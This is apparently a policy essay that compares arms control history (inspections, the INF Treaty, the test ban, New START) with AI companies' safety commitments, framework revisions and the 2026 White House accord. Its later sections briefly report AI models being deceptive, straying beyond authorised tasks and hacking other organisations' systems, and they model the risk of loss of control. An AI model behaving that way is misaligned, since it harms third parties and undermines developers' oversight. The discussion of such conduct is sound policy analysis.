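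In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. They also said that nuclear weapons should deter aggression, so none of them had to change its arsenal or its war plans. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first would have required some of them to make such changes, and only China makes that promise. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert.

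Each of these promises, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons, had a more specific measure that would have served it.

| General promise | Specific measure | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce war (1928) | Limits on armies and air forces, with inspections | Britain refused inspections, and no agreement followed |
| Pursue nuclear disarmament (1968) | Treaty banning all nuclear tests | The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
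| Never make biological weapons (1972) | Visits to laboratories | The United States rejected them in 2001 |
| Never fight a nuclear war (2022) | Continued limits on US and Russian warheads | The last treaty expired in 2026 |

### The danger of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection is a deeper obstacle to arms control than fear of cheating. A country could show that it isn't cheating by opening its bases to inspectors, but inspectors who search for banned weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the agreement.

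A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a country gains 10 if it rearms secretly and succeeds, but loses 20 if inspectors discover it. It will be honest only if the chance of discovery, *p*, is at least a third. Suppose the inspecting country gains 4 by keeping the agreement and 20*p* − 5 by attacking, because better inspections give it better targets. It will keep the agreement only if *p* is no more than 0.45. Any *p* between a third and 0.45 therefore satisfies both countries. If the inspectors' information were twice as useful, so that an attack was worth 40*p* − 5, the upper limit would fall to 0.225. No level of inspection would then satisfy both countries, although both would prefer an arms limit that both kept.

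The model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because thorough enough inspectors would catch cheating at once. The model also implies that rivals don't need inspectors if they can watch each other well enough from outside.

In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft, which a country could expand quickly from its civilian population and factories. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Satellites later let countries monitor each other's missile silos, as spies and newspapers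 had let them monitor battleships. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a similar freeze in 1964.

Iraq shows how easily observers can misread a refusal. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

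The arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off between transparency and security may not have caused all of that spending, since they chose three settings and each had other obstacles to arms control.

### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. They also visited listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

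The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. From 1986 they proposed close inspection of a single production plant, using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Under this plan the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but probably too few to matter.

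Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case in which a better design made inspections safe enough. But Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds of talks, and his government concluded that the Soviet military was resisting inspections largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. Soviet leaders may have decided that inspections were safe because they now wanted the treaty. Evidence of what they thought about the risk can't easily distinguish this from Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

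Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned later that month. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit.

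American intelligence found the Russian missile without inspectors, so detection worked. The model assumes that everyone learns of a violation once someone detects it, and that punishment follows. In practice, a government that publishes its evidence may expose its sources, and American officials did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violators and keeps complying long after they have stopped. Washington took five years to withdraw after accusing Russia, which supports this claim. Even so, the treaty had eliminated 2,692 missiles, and Europe had spent three decades with far fewer nuclear missiles based there or aimed at it.

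### Three refusals

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, and senators voted 51 to 48 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. Party politics clearly mattered too, since no Democrat voted against the treaty and only four Republicans voted for it.

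The trade-off explains little of this. The treaty relies mainly on a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles without entering anyone's bases. The network was incomplete in 1999, so doubts about detecting small tests were reasonable then, but it has since detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was under a kiloton. The worry about ageing warheads is unrelated to inspections, because a senator who thinks the country will need to test has no reason to want a ban, even if other countries comply with it.

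Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments use arms control to gain an advantage over rivals. By that reasoning the test ban should have appealed to senators, because the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and China only 45. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992 and had still not resumed 25 years after the vote. It was willing to forgo tests, as the treaty required, but not to give up the right to resume them.

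In November 2023 Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The stated reason was parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Conditional cooperation does not fully explain the decision, because Russia had ratified in 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected the treaty. The difference in 2023 was the war in Ukraine. Russia kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did, which suggests that the withdrawal was mainly a political signal.

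The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, secretly broke it by running a huge weapons programme. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol under which governments would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to deter cheats and would put national security and companies' trade secrets at risk.

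This refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's argument best. A laboratory that makes biological weapons can be small and look like one that makes vaccines, so inspectors would have to see a great deal to tell them apart. The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect, including a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the *New York Times* revealed them weeks later. In 1997, by contrast, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into chemical plants. Making nerve gas for an army takes industrial quantities of particular chemicals, which are easier to track than bacteria.

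Still, European governments with large drug industries were prepared to accept the protocol. The alternatives that the United States proposed that autumn relied largely on national laws against making biological weapons. The United States already had such a law, so the alternatives would have burdened it much less than the protocol.

### The record in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that the Biden administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions, despite calls for a shorter extension tied to further talks.

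Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He argued that it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian bomber bases after Ukraine had attacked them, which he said it did with Western help. If he meant it, he feared almost exactly the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, even though the treaty's inspections had worked for a decade. The trade-off can evidently become severe after both sides have accepted it. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

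The 130 states at the NPT review conference that spring generally voiced support for the treaty but could not agree on even a general declaration, the conference's eight-page final document, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). One important reason was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. As an NPT member, Iran was already bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the argument was more about blame than about any new duty.

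Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. That might produce an agreed text, but a text would not have removed the continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear technology that Khotcholava (2026) describes in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*.

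Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended with an agreed text in November 2026, after Russia weakened it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

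Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened on the last night of the talks. Most countries wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2 a.m. they had retreated to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

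Inspecting autonomous weapons would be very difficult because a drone that a pilot steers and one that picks its own targets may differ only in their software. Inspectors would have to examine the code, as they might for AI development generally. But Russia balked at the word "negotiate" long before anyone had to settle who would inspect what. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Campaigners say that Russia and the United States simply want more freedom to build these weapons, and nothing in the talks contradicts that.

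Military AI more broadly has its own declaration, which came out of the third Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, on the day New START expired. The declaration is not binding, and it asks governments, for example, to "consider" risk assessments and to share information about their policies where this is consistent with national security.

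According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, more than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 summit's declaration and more than 60 the 2024 one, but only 40 had endorsed the 2026 one by late February. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. They include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, but not the United States, China or Russia. The United States had endorsed both earlier declarations, and China the first.

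Since the declaration requires so little, its demands alone can't explain why fewer countries are signing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, reported that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. China didn't sign, though its delegate expressed support for global governance of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In the Reuters report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want restrictions but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. That fear is a weak reason to refuse a declaration that limits nobody, though it is a good reason to refuse binding limits.

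The drafters also left out the measure most likely to bind states, a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An expert commission had recommended the agreement, and Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024. Yet RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

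### Do declarations matter anyway?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo has helped hold leaders back, and public declarations help sustain it. Fear of retaliation could also explain this restraint, but not in American wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Vietnam, unless leaders feared that those countries' allies would respond. The taboo seems weaker among the public. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

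The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defend even the Kellogg-Briand Pact. In *The Internationalists* (2017), they argue that it ended the legal right to conquer territory, gave the Allies a basis for prosecuting Nazi leaders for aggressive war, and helped make conquest much rarer. But the lasting fall in conquest came after the Second World War, when nuclear weapons, American power and the United Nations Charter also discouraged it, so the pact's effect is impossible to isolate.

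Some declarations have led to stronger treaties, though slowly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and it provided for no inspections. Governments banned possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members of the 1993 treaty had declared. We can't tell how much the protocol contributed to these later bans, and declarations that led to treaties are easier to remember than those that didn't.

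The test ban gives the clearest evidence that a vague promise can help. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only three. They promised in the treaty's preamble to seek an end to all tests. Little came of this until 1995, when members of the NPT had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons cited Article VI and asked for something in return for an extension, and the conference set a 1996 deadline for completing a comprehensive test ban, which negotiators met.

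By 1995, Article VI of the NPT had been in force for 25 years. It became useful when the states that had received its promise had something to withhold. That year, they gave up this bargaining power by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

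## What have AI companies promised, and what happened when the promises became costly?

The governments that met in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons could not agree to negotiate limits, but some AI companies have promised in writing to stop under certain conditions. Companies have mostly kept the promises that demanded little of them. Several rewrote more demanding promises that were close to taking effect, though a few also gave up money or a finished model to follow a safety rule.

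The table lists the main joint promises.

| Date | Promise | Most precise part | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | None | Nobody |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Test models and reward outsiders who report flaws | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Stop if safeguards can't keep risks below a threshold | Each company checks itself |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Hire an external auditor and set up a board committee | Auditors whom the company hires |

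### From one sentence to a threshold

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The 22-word statement does not specify who should act, what they should do or who should pay, so people who disagreed about all of those things could sign it, as with the constitutional phrases Sunstein describes.

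Two months later, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model). They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments, on researching social risks and tackling society's greatest challenges, were so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

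Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the commitments also changed. The July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released all its models without any obligation under the commitments. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

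At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Each framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below a threshold. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure once a model crosses a stated threshold. Unlike the earlier joint promises, it could require a company to give up a product. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed one.

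Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. At least eight of the twenty had therefore published none ten months after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

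### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reviewed the companies' 2023 commitments a year later. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders who reported flaws, as promised, but excluded important ones, such as ways to get a model to help with misuse. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention that ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a step towards self-copying.

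The commitment to test models did not specify how long the tests should take. OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, according to the Washington Post, and a whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

Wang and colleagues measured compliance more systematically. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies received a point for every indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it met. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

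Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Weak protection would be serious because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

But a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against spies. Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, and Meta, which also scored zero, released the weights of its main models publicly. The scores could also be too high, since a point shows only that a company reported doing something.

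The scores also can't show whether companies would have done the same without promising anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. We would expect this if companies already working on safety were more willing to sign. Von Stein found a similar pattern among governments that accepted the IMF's rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, for example six months after making it, partly to show whether the commitment changed anything.

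### Two promises that fell due

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after its two leaders resigned.

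This promise looks precise because it includes a percentage, but it had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver. It also resembles the health ministry's vaccine pledge. The team that depended on OpenAI's promise had to ask for chips from people who had products to launch.

In the other example, the promise would have been much easier to keep. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, which it called experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. The delay was a minor lapse, but people were using the model in the meantime, and Google would have lost little by waiting for the report except time against its competitors.

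### Rewriting the safety frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

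The reasoning behind the clause is that a second dangerous model adds little danger once the first is available. This makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival's model, released without safeguards, brings a 5 per cent chance of disaster in a year. If the danger is that a terrorist will use it to make a weapon, a second such model adds little, because the terrorist already has the first. But if the danger is that the model itself will escape control, each model adds a separate chance of disaster, and a second one with the same risk raises the total to 9.75 per cent.

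Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, already had a similar exception by its second version. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create the same danger without them. In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the higher security standard that the policy required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, about a week before it first had to meet that standard. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to systems that handle the model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the change.

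The bigger revision came in February 2026. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The new version dropped the promise to stop on its own. Time magazine, which interviewed the company's leaders, reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It separately listed the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

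Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest level of security without government help.

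The argument about rivals follows the same logic as the earlier example of ten companies, in which a company that adopts a safety measure alone loses by it. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when others won't. The more relevant change may be that binding rules had not followed, although Anthropic had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar limits. The promise had also become much more expensive. Anthropic began selling its models only in 2023, and by February 2026 its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year.

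Making the promise depend on being ahead creates another problem. If two companies each believe they are level with the other, neither will slow down, however worried both are. The experiment on AI races described earlier points to the same problem.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the reasons for the change but worried about losing a clear trigger. Without one, danger could grow gradually without ever forcing a decision. Anthropic's regular risk reports could still warn of danger, but someone would then have to decide how to respond.

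Both companies could make these changes because they wrote the policies themselves. Anthropic's board had to approve revisions, which is a stronger check than a chief executive's word, but the company could still revise its policy if the board agreed. In Fearon's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands almost entirely through its reputation.

AI companies do not always announce changes to their safety commitments. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) describes a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. In 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of some specially trained versions of its models, a change missing from its list of revisions. Dropping a protocol can be sensible if it wasted effort, but outsiders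 can judge that only if they know it was dropped.

### Costs that companies did bear

Anthropic also followed its policy at some expense. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it turned on the stricter safeguards its policy required. These included filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic still released the model on schedule, so the burden was modest.

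A dispute with the US government cost Anthropic more. The company had a Defense Department contract worth up to 200 million dollars that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the same month it revised its scaling policy, Anthropic refused the department's demand to remove those limits. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. The refusal also brought it favourable publicity and new users, but it could not have counted on those to make up for the loss. However, keeping an existing restriction on one customer is different from stopping development while rivals continue.

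OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company holding back a product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

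OpenAI lost whatever it had spent developing the model, but only some weeks of sales, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That is still a real cost, and a company that cared only about appearances might have released the model and played down the test results.

But releasing an unreliable model had also become riskier for OpenAI. Its agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which led to a class action. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. The report was published the day after OpenAI halted the release. Altman said he wanted to make confident safety claims so that people would not be anxious. OpenAI may therefore have become more careful partly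 because carelessness had become riskier, much as governments cut more emissions when solar panels became cheaper.

### The accord of September 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). In August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public could not check which models it covered or whether companies were complying.

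On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had come up with the idea and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The accord is less than 400 words long and has four parts, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full. Each company promised:

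- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important way, because it has no thresholds and no promise to stop developing a model. But it is stronger on verification, since none of the earlier joint promises required an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls were working. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, however, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish them.

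Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to. For a company with a large safety team and outside testers, the accord added little beyond formal board oversight. xAI, which had been slow to publish a framework, may have had to do more. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so rules for developing models affect a small part of its business.

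Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke the rules, but told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore voluntary codes when calls for regulation are growing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI open.

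More than 30 people met Trump, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but neither company signed. Their refusal is hard to interpret because both had accepted similar duties before. Both had made the 2023 commitments, scored at least 60 per cent in the study by Wang and colleagues, and published safety frameworks. Microsoft develops its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer signed either, which matters to any company whose willingness to slow down depends on what its rivals do.

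### What the December deadlines settle

The accord originally had no deadlines. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee it, but the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By mid-October it had begun work and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories, and the White House published the deadlines they had agreed on. The table lists those deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) and what each leaves open.

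| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
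| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | Whether the meeting has to take place |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a date it agreed to. The board meeting is less certain. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

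*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor models. The September text gives the companies some guidance by mentioning cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company that monitored only those areas would not check, for example, whether a model deceives its developers, one of the problems that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

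Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing can easily afford to hire an auditor and form a team. The accord would become costly if an auditor found a serious fault in a model about to go on sale. The company would have promised to fix the fault, but not to delay the launch until it was fixed.

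## How have AI companies and governments responded to proposals for binding limits?

AI companies have mostly accepted laws that make them publish their safety policies, and resisted laws that could make them pay damages or let an official stop a model. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest companies began asking for the tougher laws, but by then the US government was reluctant to adopt them.

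### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only a handful of companies could afford. Those companies would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, pay for a yearly independent audit, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued a company that failed to comply.

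The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. This gave the statement's signatories a specific measure to support or oppose.

| Signatory of the 2023 statement | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | Supported it |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | His organisation's political arm co-sponsored it |
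| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google objected to it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI opposed it |

The bill would have cost the companies that objected a lot and the two researchers nothing. But Elon Musk, who had not signed the statement and whose company xAI would have come under the bill, said California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it. The researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it, which was consistent with their past views, since they had never accepted that extinction was a serious worry.

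OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving. The federal measures OpenAI supported became much less demanding than the state bill. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But the federal AI safety bill OpenAI endorsed in 2024 relied on voluntary testing, and in March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI may simply have asked for what it thought a new administration would grant.

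Anthropic behaved more like a critic with specific doubts. In July 2024 it listed its conditions, including that the state should not be able to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic moved towards support but never fully endorsed the bill. Its conditions also made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic.

The best argument against SB 1047 concerned models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded or stop people from altering them. Developers who could be sued for what strangers did might stop publishing weights, which would hurt the startups and universities that build on those models, even though the bill exempted them. Wiener amended the bill so that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled, and anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a model became responsible for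 the modified version. These changes answered much of the objection, but a developer could still be liable for modifications that cost less.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a size threshold but mostly requires companies to publish and report, so the threshold was probably not his main reason for the veto. An expert group he had convened recommended starting with transparency, so he may have been following its advice as well as avoiding a fight with the industry.

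### The European code

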